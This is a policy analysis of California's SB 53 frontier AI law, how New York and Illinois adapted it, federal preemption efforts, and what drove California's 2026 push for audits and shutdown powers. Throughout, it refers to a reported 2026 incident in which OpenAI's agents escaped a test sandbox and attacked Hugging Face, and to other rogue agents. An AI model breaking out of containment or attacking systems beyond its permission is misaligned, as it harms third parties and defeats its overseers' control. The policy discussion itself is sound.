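SB 53 became a floor for incident reporting, fines and audits, but a ceiling on how safe a model must be. New York and Illinois copied most of it, but gave developers less time to report incidents and raised the fines for repeat violations. Illinois also required the outside audits that California had dropped. Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach. New York's legislature had passed a bill that did, but Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it with one based on SB 53.

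### New York before and after SB 53

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely resembled SB 1047 when State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required yearly audits, protected whistleblowers, and set fines of up to 5 percent of a developer's training costs for a first violation and 15 percent after that.

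Legislators took out the audits and the whistleblower rules before they passed the bill on June 12, 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other main sponsor, thought New York's labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. (The law firm guide Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both cuts to Hochul's later amendments, which is wrong.)

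The June bill still had SB 1047's central rule that a developer could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

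New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to change it the following year through "chapter amendments". In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with SB 53 almost word for word, Lapowsky reported in Transformer (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). An anonymous source complained to Lapowsky that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling". Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

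The local tech lobby apparently had not asked for this much. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, which represents the city's tech companies, preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. National opponents had been more aggressive. A group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York, and a political committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. One source guessed that the committee had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

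Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The sponsors had won back several points by then, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours start once they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas under SB 53 they must describe only how they approach it.

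The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can write rules, and from 2028 its annual reports can recommend changes to any part of the act. California's update clause covers only the definitions of who must comply, so New York's version of SB 53 will be easier to strengthen than the original.

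The sponsors lost the distillation rule and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York also replaced training costs with SB 53's revenue threshold for deciding which developers to cover.

The amendments also brought SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, including its gaps, to New York. Under Gounardes's original bill, a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested was an incident if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying. Under the amended law, a developer can argue against reporting such an attack on the same grounds that Cal OES accepted in California. The new office might be able to fix this by rule, because the law lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

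SB 53 thus made New York's law weaker than the June bill. But without SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 gave her a text that another Democratic governor had signed and that the big developers could accept. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the proposed rewrite and a veto, since the companies already owed the same duties in California and New York would mainly gain the power to punish them too. That was a fair criticism of Hochul's first offer, but less so of the final law.

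Bores told City & State that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". He was right about deadlines and fines, but SB 53 had just served as a ceiling when it came to letting a state forbid the release of a dangerous model.

### Illinois added the audit

Illinois passed a stronger law five months later with hardly any opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and that the House passed it 110–0 six days later. Eleven of the bill's sponsors were Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, three days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the attack could not have influenced the law.

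The Illinois law has the same core as SB 53, including a frontier AI framework with ten topics, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A separate bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, evidently modeled on California's CalCompute.

The Illinois act's main addition to SB 53's requirements is a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting on January 1, 2028. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation, and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's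 emergency management agency and Attorney General. SB 53 included a similar audit requirement for about six weeks in 2025, but it would have started two years later than the Illinois one.

Like that audit, the Illinois one does not assess whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a company with weak promises could pass every year. The published report could still help outsiders notice vague promises.

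OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, describes amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit must contain and how proprietary information would be protected. Legislators also delayed the framework and audit requirements until 2028 and specified that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

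Illinois also requires developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of whistleblower reports. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
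| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

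New York and Illinois modeled their laws on SB 53, which now has the longest reporting deadline and the lowest maximum fine of the three. But SB 53 is the only one in force, so nobody has yet had to comply with the provisions that New York and Illinois added. Congress could override those provisions before anyone has to.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026.

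The order did not stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Berman and Oberfield (2025) called this an "ostensible act of defiance" in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the administration.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes Congress or a court, and in March 2026 Cooley advised developers to keep complying with California's and New York's laws until one of them acted. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a court challenge to SB 53, and the guides that Cooley, Davis Wright Tremaine, and Levi and colleagues wrote for developers that year mention none.

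SB 53 would not be easy to challenge in court. Congress has passed no law on frontier models for it to conflict with, and many of the companies it regulates are based in California. A First Amendment challenge may be stronger, because SB 53 compels companies to publish statements about a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of speech.

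A stricter California law would face a different legal risk under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from placing excessive burdens on trade with other states. New York limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating there, and MultiState thinks this could help protect it. SB 53 has no such express limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply elsewhere. The missing limit hardly matters while the law's main duty is to publish documents. But if California ordered a company to shut down a model, customers in Texas could lose it too, and the Justice Department would have a much better case.

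Congress is the greater threat to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in March 2026, when Hochul signed the amendments that brought New York into line with California, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The bill that senators were drafting in September would have done so in return for a federal duty of care. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

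A federal law could set minimum duties and let states add to them, or it could forbid states to go further. Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that some people had suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, and Wiener said in February 2026 that it would make a good one. If Congress adopted SB 53 and barred states from anything stricter, SB 53 would become a legal ceiling for every state, including California, and the federal law would block most of what Newsom's administration recommended in November.

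### Would a stricter California rule break the match?

Companies usually offer the same model nationwide, so they have reason to want every state to require the same framework and reports, which would let them prepare one set of documents. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final RAISE Act because it reduced "patchwork policy" and made expectations clearer. By July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine was describing the three laws as a de facto national standard. On this view, California should leave SB 53 unchanged, because each new rule would raise costs and give Congress another reason to step in.

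The harmonization argument is weak for many of the changes California is considering, because the three laws already differ and a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on the morning of Monday, March 1, 2027, it must report to New York by Thursday morning but has until March 16 to report to California. A 72-hour deadline in California would add very little work, because the company could send Sacramento the report it had already written for New York. The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's administration recommended would move the company's earliest deadline from Thursday to Wednesday.

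Audits are similar, as long as the states accept the same auditors. A developer that operates in Illinois will need an audit from 2028 anyway, and the same auditor could check compliance in both states.

Harmonization is a much better argument against having each state write its own baseline safety standards. If California required one test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons and New York required another, a company could not satisfy both by doing the harder one. It would have to run both tests, and the results might call for different safeguards. A national standard would be better in that case, provided Congress wrote one.

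Aligning state laws with California's has not given the states much protection from federal preemption so far. The White House kept pushing for preemption while New York was revising its law to match SB 53. If Congress wants to protect developers from state regulation, it can override three identical laws as easily as three different ones.

Another argument for staying close to SB 53 is that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, makes this case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point." His point is strong against detailed technical standards but weaker against the Illinois audit, which prescribes no technical method and can adapt as a developer's framework changes.

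The phrase "starting point" also leaves open what comes next. In a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree with much of Bailey's reasoning, warning that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies. But they warn that waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks, and they write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They value disclosure for the evidence it provides for later rules, so other states' copies of SB 53 should be useful to them even where they add nothing to it, because a second and third state will also be collecting incident reports.

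### Three laws are harder to undo than one

If California repealed SB 53, large developers would still have nearly the same duties in New York and Illinois. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company is unlikely to avoid these duties by leaving those states. Many Republicans in the Illinois House also voted for oversight of frontier AI while a Republican president campaigned against it. In 2024, SB 1047 had divided even California's Democrats.

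The laws' similarity is also a weakness. If a court ruled that California's disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, developers could use the same reasoning against nearly identical clauses in the other two states. The audit requirement would be less vulnerable to that argument, but the duty to publish the audit's results might be just as vulnerable.

On balance, other states' copying of SB 53 has left California more room to go further than it had at the end of 2025. The idea that SB 53 was the agreed limit was somewhat persuasive in the months after Hochul's rewrite, but it became hard to defend once Illinois required audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is also no direct evidence that the idea kept California's legislators from proposing more. Like California and New York, Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own,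 but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress can still override the Illinois law outright. California's legislators can adopt both the audit requirement and the condition on federal standards, which would bring their state back into line with Illinois.

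## How much of the 2026 turn was due to SB 53?

SB 53 probably had a large influence on the form of California's turn toward mandatory standards in autumn 2026, but little on its timing. The summer's incidents explain the timing better, and Newsom might well have asked for similar powers without SB 53.

Three hypothetical scenarios help separate the causes of the 2026 turn. In the first, Newsom signs SB 1047 in 2024. In the second, California passes no frontier AI law after the veto. In the third, SB 53 takes effect but the incidents of 2026 never happen.

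### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

A former OpenAI employee, whom Mission Local did not name, estimated "very roughly" that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The employee gave no calculation, but the estimate matches the dates for audits. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits starting on January 1, 2026. Illinois's audit requirement starts exactly two years later, on January 1, 2028. California's would start the same day if the state passes an ordinary bill in 2027 and gives companies no extra time to comply.

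Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, made a related argument. He said that if SB 1047 had taken effect, the state could have started setting up mandatory audits, and companies would have had to take further measures against loss of control. Calvin was not neutral, but an early start would have helped because auditors get better with practice.

It's less clear that audits would have come early enough to matter in July 2026. SB 1047 required one audit a year, so OpenAI's first auditor might still have been at work when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Auditors were also scarce. The duty of reasonable care might have done more than the audits, because it would have applied from January 2025.

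The two-year estimate also assumes that SB 1047 would have survived. Companies that had fought the bill could have sued. Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws would have had a much better example of a burdensome state law. Illinois passed a strengthened copy of SB 53 with hardly any opposition. It is hard to imagine a copy of SB 1047 doing as well, so California might have been further ahead, with fewer states following it.

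Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the attack. His argument is about who should regulate and does not address the two-year estimate.

There is moderate evidence that California lost about two years on audits, but it lost them through the veto of SB 1047, a year before SB 53 became law. Blaming SB 53 would require showing that Newsom would otherwise have accepted a stronger law in 2025 or 2026, and nothing he did before September 2026 suggests that.

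### The governor's office and its answer

The most direct evidence that SB 53 relieved pressure on Newsom is that his office could point to it when asked about the veto. In September 2026, his spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local by email that its inquiry ignored his signing of SB 53, which addressed "the emergence of frontier AI".

This is still only one email, and Gallegos was defending a two-year-old veto. A case where the governor's office cited SB 53 to reject a new bill would be much better evidence, but there is no public record of one. The answer also did not hold for long, because Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on September 18.

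Gallegos also wrote that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That overstates the law's flexibility, and ARI had complained in November 2025 that the law "lacks updateability". The law's narrow review clause can't have caused the turn, because the Department of Technology's advice starts only in 2027, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Newsom gave the job of advising to a different agency and asked much broader questions.

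### If California had passed no law after the veto

The federal government is a rough comparison, because it had no frontier safety law and turned in the same direction. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large developers to hire a federally licensed assessor twice a year. The assessor would check whether the developer complied with the act. The assessor would also check whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which even the Illinois audit does not cover.

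By early December Congress had three more ambitious proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The Trump administration had spent a year campaigning against state AI laws, so it was presumably not trying to build on California's.

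The comparison is imperfect because Obernolte and Schiff both represent California, and the June draft, as the Assembly committee summarizes it, regulates "large frontier developers" and their frameworks, much as SB 53 does. Draft bills are also weak evidence because they are easy to write. The White House deadline is better evidence, and it suggests that the demand for outside checks did not depend on a transparency law being in place first.

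Some of what followed in California would have happened without SB 53. SB 813 was already an AI bill when Newsom signed SB 53, and Bauer-Kahan had introduced AB 1405 in February 2025 with Wiener as coauthor, according to LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405 Compare Versions*. When SB 53 still included an audit requirement, San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reported that the requirement's 2030 start date would leave time for companion legislation to set auditing standards. The audit bills look more like part of the same effort as SB 53 than a result of it.

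The best argument that SB 53 delayed tougher rules is that without it, a frontier bill might have been pending when the attack became public. If SB 53 had failed in 2025, Wiener or someone else might have tried again in 2026, as legislators did when they answered the veto of a strict chatbot bill with two new ones. The Legislature could then have strengthened that bill in the last weeks of its session.

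SB 813 is evidence against it, because McNerney weakened that bill in August, while the attack was being widely covered in the news. A bill with binding duties for frontier developers would have faced the same governor and more opposition than SB 813 did.

There is fairly good evidence that California would have moved toward outside checks without SB 53, but any estimate of when or how far is mostly guesswork.

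### Do the newer measures build on SB 53?

If later measures built on SB 53, they would amend it, reuse its definitions, or rely on the documents and agencies it put in place. SB 53's main provisions are in Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code. The table compares them with the CalMatters text of AB 1405, the GovBuddy text of SB 813, Newsom's September order and the November recommendations.

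| | Changes SB 53's chapter? | Uses SB 53's own terms? | Relies on SB 53's documents or agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | No | No | Only indirectly: auditors may check compliance with any state law, including SB 53 |
| SB 813 (law) | No | No | No |
| September order | No, but asks about amendments | Yes, including "large frontier developers" and "critical safety incidents" | Yes: asks about verifying SB 53 filings and has Cal OES consulted |
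| November report (proposed) | Would require changes | Yes, for incident reporting | Yes: Cal OES consulted |

The two laws are separate from SB 53. Each adds its own chapter to the Government Code, and the only notable definition they share with SB 53 is a general definition of artificial intelligence that California also uses elsewhere.

SB 53 left a few small traces in other bills. SB 813's rule on redactions repeats SB 53's almost word for word, including the duty to keep the unredacted text for five years. In the summary of existing law at the top of AB 1405, the Legislature's lawyers replaced a passage on automated decision systems with one on SB 53, which suggests that by 2026 they saw frontier safety as an obvious subject for audits.

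But lawmakers and governors can borrow wording from a bill that never became law. SB 813's clause on audits as evidence and the "kill switch" in Newsom's order both drew on SB 1047. Borrowed wording is therefore weak evidence of whether Newsom's signing of SB 53 mattered.

The September order depends on SB 53 in a way that the two laws don't. In the order, the state describes SB 53 as having "established baseline requirements". Two of the order's four questions, on verifying the documents that companies file and on redefining critical safety incidents, would make no sense without SB 53. The other two, on shutdown and on assessors inside labs, draw more on SB 1047 and SB 813.

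Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that early policy choices "can create enduring path dependencies", meaning that later lawmakers may be stuck with them. One test is whether lawmakers kept choices that had already drawn criticism. New York and Illinois did so when they copied SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for who must comply, although the panel had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53 has constrained lawmakers much less on what developers must do. Under the November report's proposal, the state's standards would replace the developer's own.

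Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills drawing on the November report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*), and those bills may soon provide better evidence. If they amend Chapter 25.1, SB 53 will have become the framework for California's frontier rules, but if they set up a separate system, as SB 813 did, it will look more like a forerunner.

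### A gap that somebody could fix

People who think SB 53 helped have a good reply to the charge of delay, which is that putting a law into force can publicly expose its flaws. In August 2026, Cal OES told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Critics, who until then could say only that the law was weak, could now point to its list of four kinds of incident and ask for it to be rewritten. Newsom's order raised that question, and the November report recommended a wider list.

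This is the strongest evidence that SB 53 itself affected what came next, because every step is on record. SB 53 also made the change easier to ask for. After the attack, OpenAI could call on California to strengthen an existing law without endorsing SB 1047, which it had helped to defeat.

The gap explains only part of the turn, though. The Legislature could fix the list of incidents just by amending a definition, but the November proposals on testing, shutdown and recursive self-improvement go far beyond that.

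There is little sign that SB 53 also produced the evidence for better rules that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope for. Companies, outside researchers and reporters had told the public about the rogue agents that Newsom cited in his order. Cal OES may have used confidential incident reports when it advised on the November recommendations, but nobody outside the government can tell.

A law can also change later politics by giving officials new work and expertise, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. If that had happened here, Cal OES should have been among the first to ask for broader reporting, but it publicly defended the threshold in August and again in its statement to Mission Local. The agency may be gaining expertise, as Michael Chen, who helped write the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, now works there.

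### Did SB 53's sponsors carry on the campaign?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode Justice (now Encode), Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as SB 53's three sponsors. Two of them kept pushing for AI regulation in 2026.

Encode asked for changes to SB 813's commission before the attack and criticized OpenAI's handling of the attack afterward. Secure AI Project contributed to the amendments to the Illinois bill that requires audits. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside said the November report took "the challenge of the moment seriously", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), and urged Newsom and the Legislature to put it into law. There is little public record of Economic Security California Action in the 2026 campaign for frontier rules. Its national affiliate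 had celebrated SB 53 for CalCompute, so safety mandates may never have been the group's main interest.

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also kept working on the issue. On September 3, he joined other lawmakers, including Alex Bores of New York, in calling on frontier companies to slow down.

None of this shows that SB 53 created the campaign. Encode and Economic Security California Action had already sponsored SB 1047, so they would probably have kept campaigning if SB 53 had failed too. SB 813 had a different sponsor, Fathom. The Senate Judiciary Committee said in 2025 that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers that the bill, as then written, would have created.

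The field is also so small that the same names will turn up in every campaign, whatever caused it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. Moses, who was looking for ways to help, gave shutdown powers only medium priority because he expected some version to pass without further effort. If he is right, the sponsors' work did not make the difference by November.

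### If the incidents had not happened

If OpenAI's sandbox had held and the other companies had found nothing in their logs, SB 53 would have been in force for nine months by September 2026 with no publicly known failure of its reporting rules. In May, Newsom was treating frontier safety as something California had already led on, and Wiener had put off bringing back audits until there was a new governor. Newsom would probably not have ordered a review that September.

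Pressure was growing before July, however, and some of it built on SB 53. The clearest case is Illinois, where legislators took California's law and added an audit in May. MultiState (2025) had expected something like this, writing in October 2025 that SB 53 "lays a foundation for policymakers to build from". SB 813, with standards written by the state, was also moving through the California Assembly before the attack.

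Other pressure for regulation predated SB 53. Amodei called in June for binding rules and mandatory testing, but Anthropic had already written in March 2024, 18 months before Newsom signed SB 53, that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement. The company later became less patient.

Without the incidents, the most likely result would have been a fight over mandatory audits in 2027, under a new governor and with Illinois as the model. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) in September that she had "been saying that 2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", which suggests that the latest news was not her only reason for predicting this. A state power to shut down models would have been much less likely.

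Recursive self-improvement might have prompted the 2026 turn anyway. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the November alarm largely to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development work. That alarm did not depend on any agent escaping from a test. The alarm probably helps explain why the November report proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's September order had not mentioned.

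There is a strong case that the incidents were decisive for the September order. Newsom gave them as a reason at the time, and his office again cited "dozens of recent incidents" when he announced the November report. The timing fits these stated reasons, though politicians don't always give their real ones. By December, officials in Washington were also demanding outside audits, even though they had no law like SB 53 to repair.

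The same incidents would probably have led to calls for stricter rules under any of these laws, or under none, but the law in force would have changed what people asked for. Under SB 1047, they would have asked whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care and whether its auditor had missed something. With no law, they would have argued about whether California should regulate frontier developers at all. SB 53 had already created a reporting duty, so one of the first questions from its critics was why OpenAI's agents could break into another company without triggering that duty.
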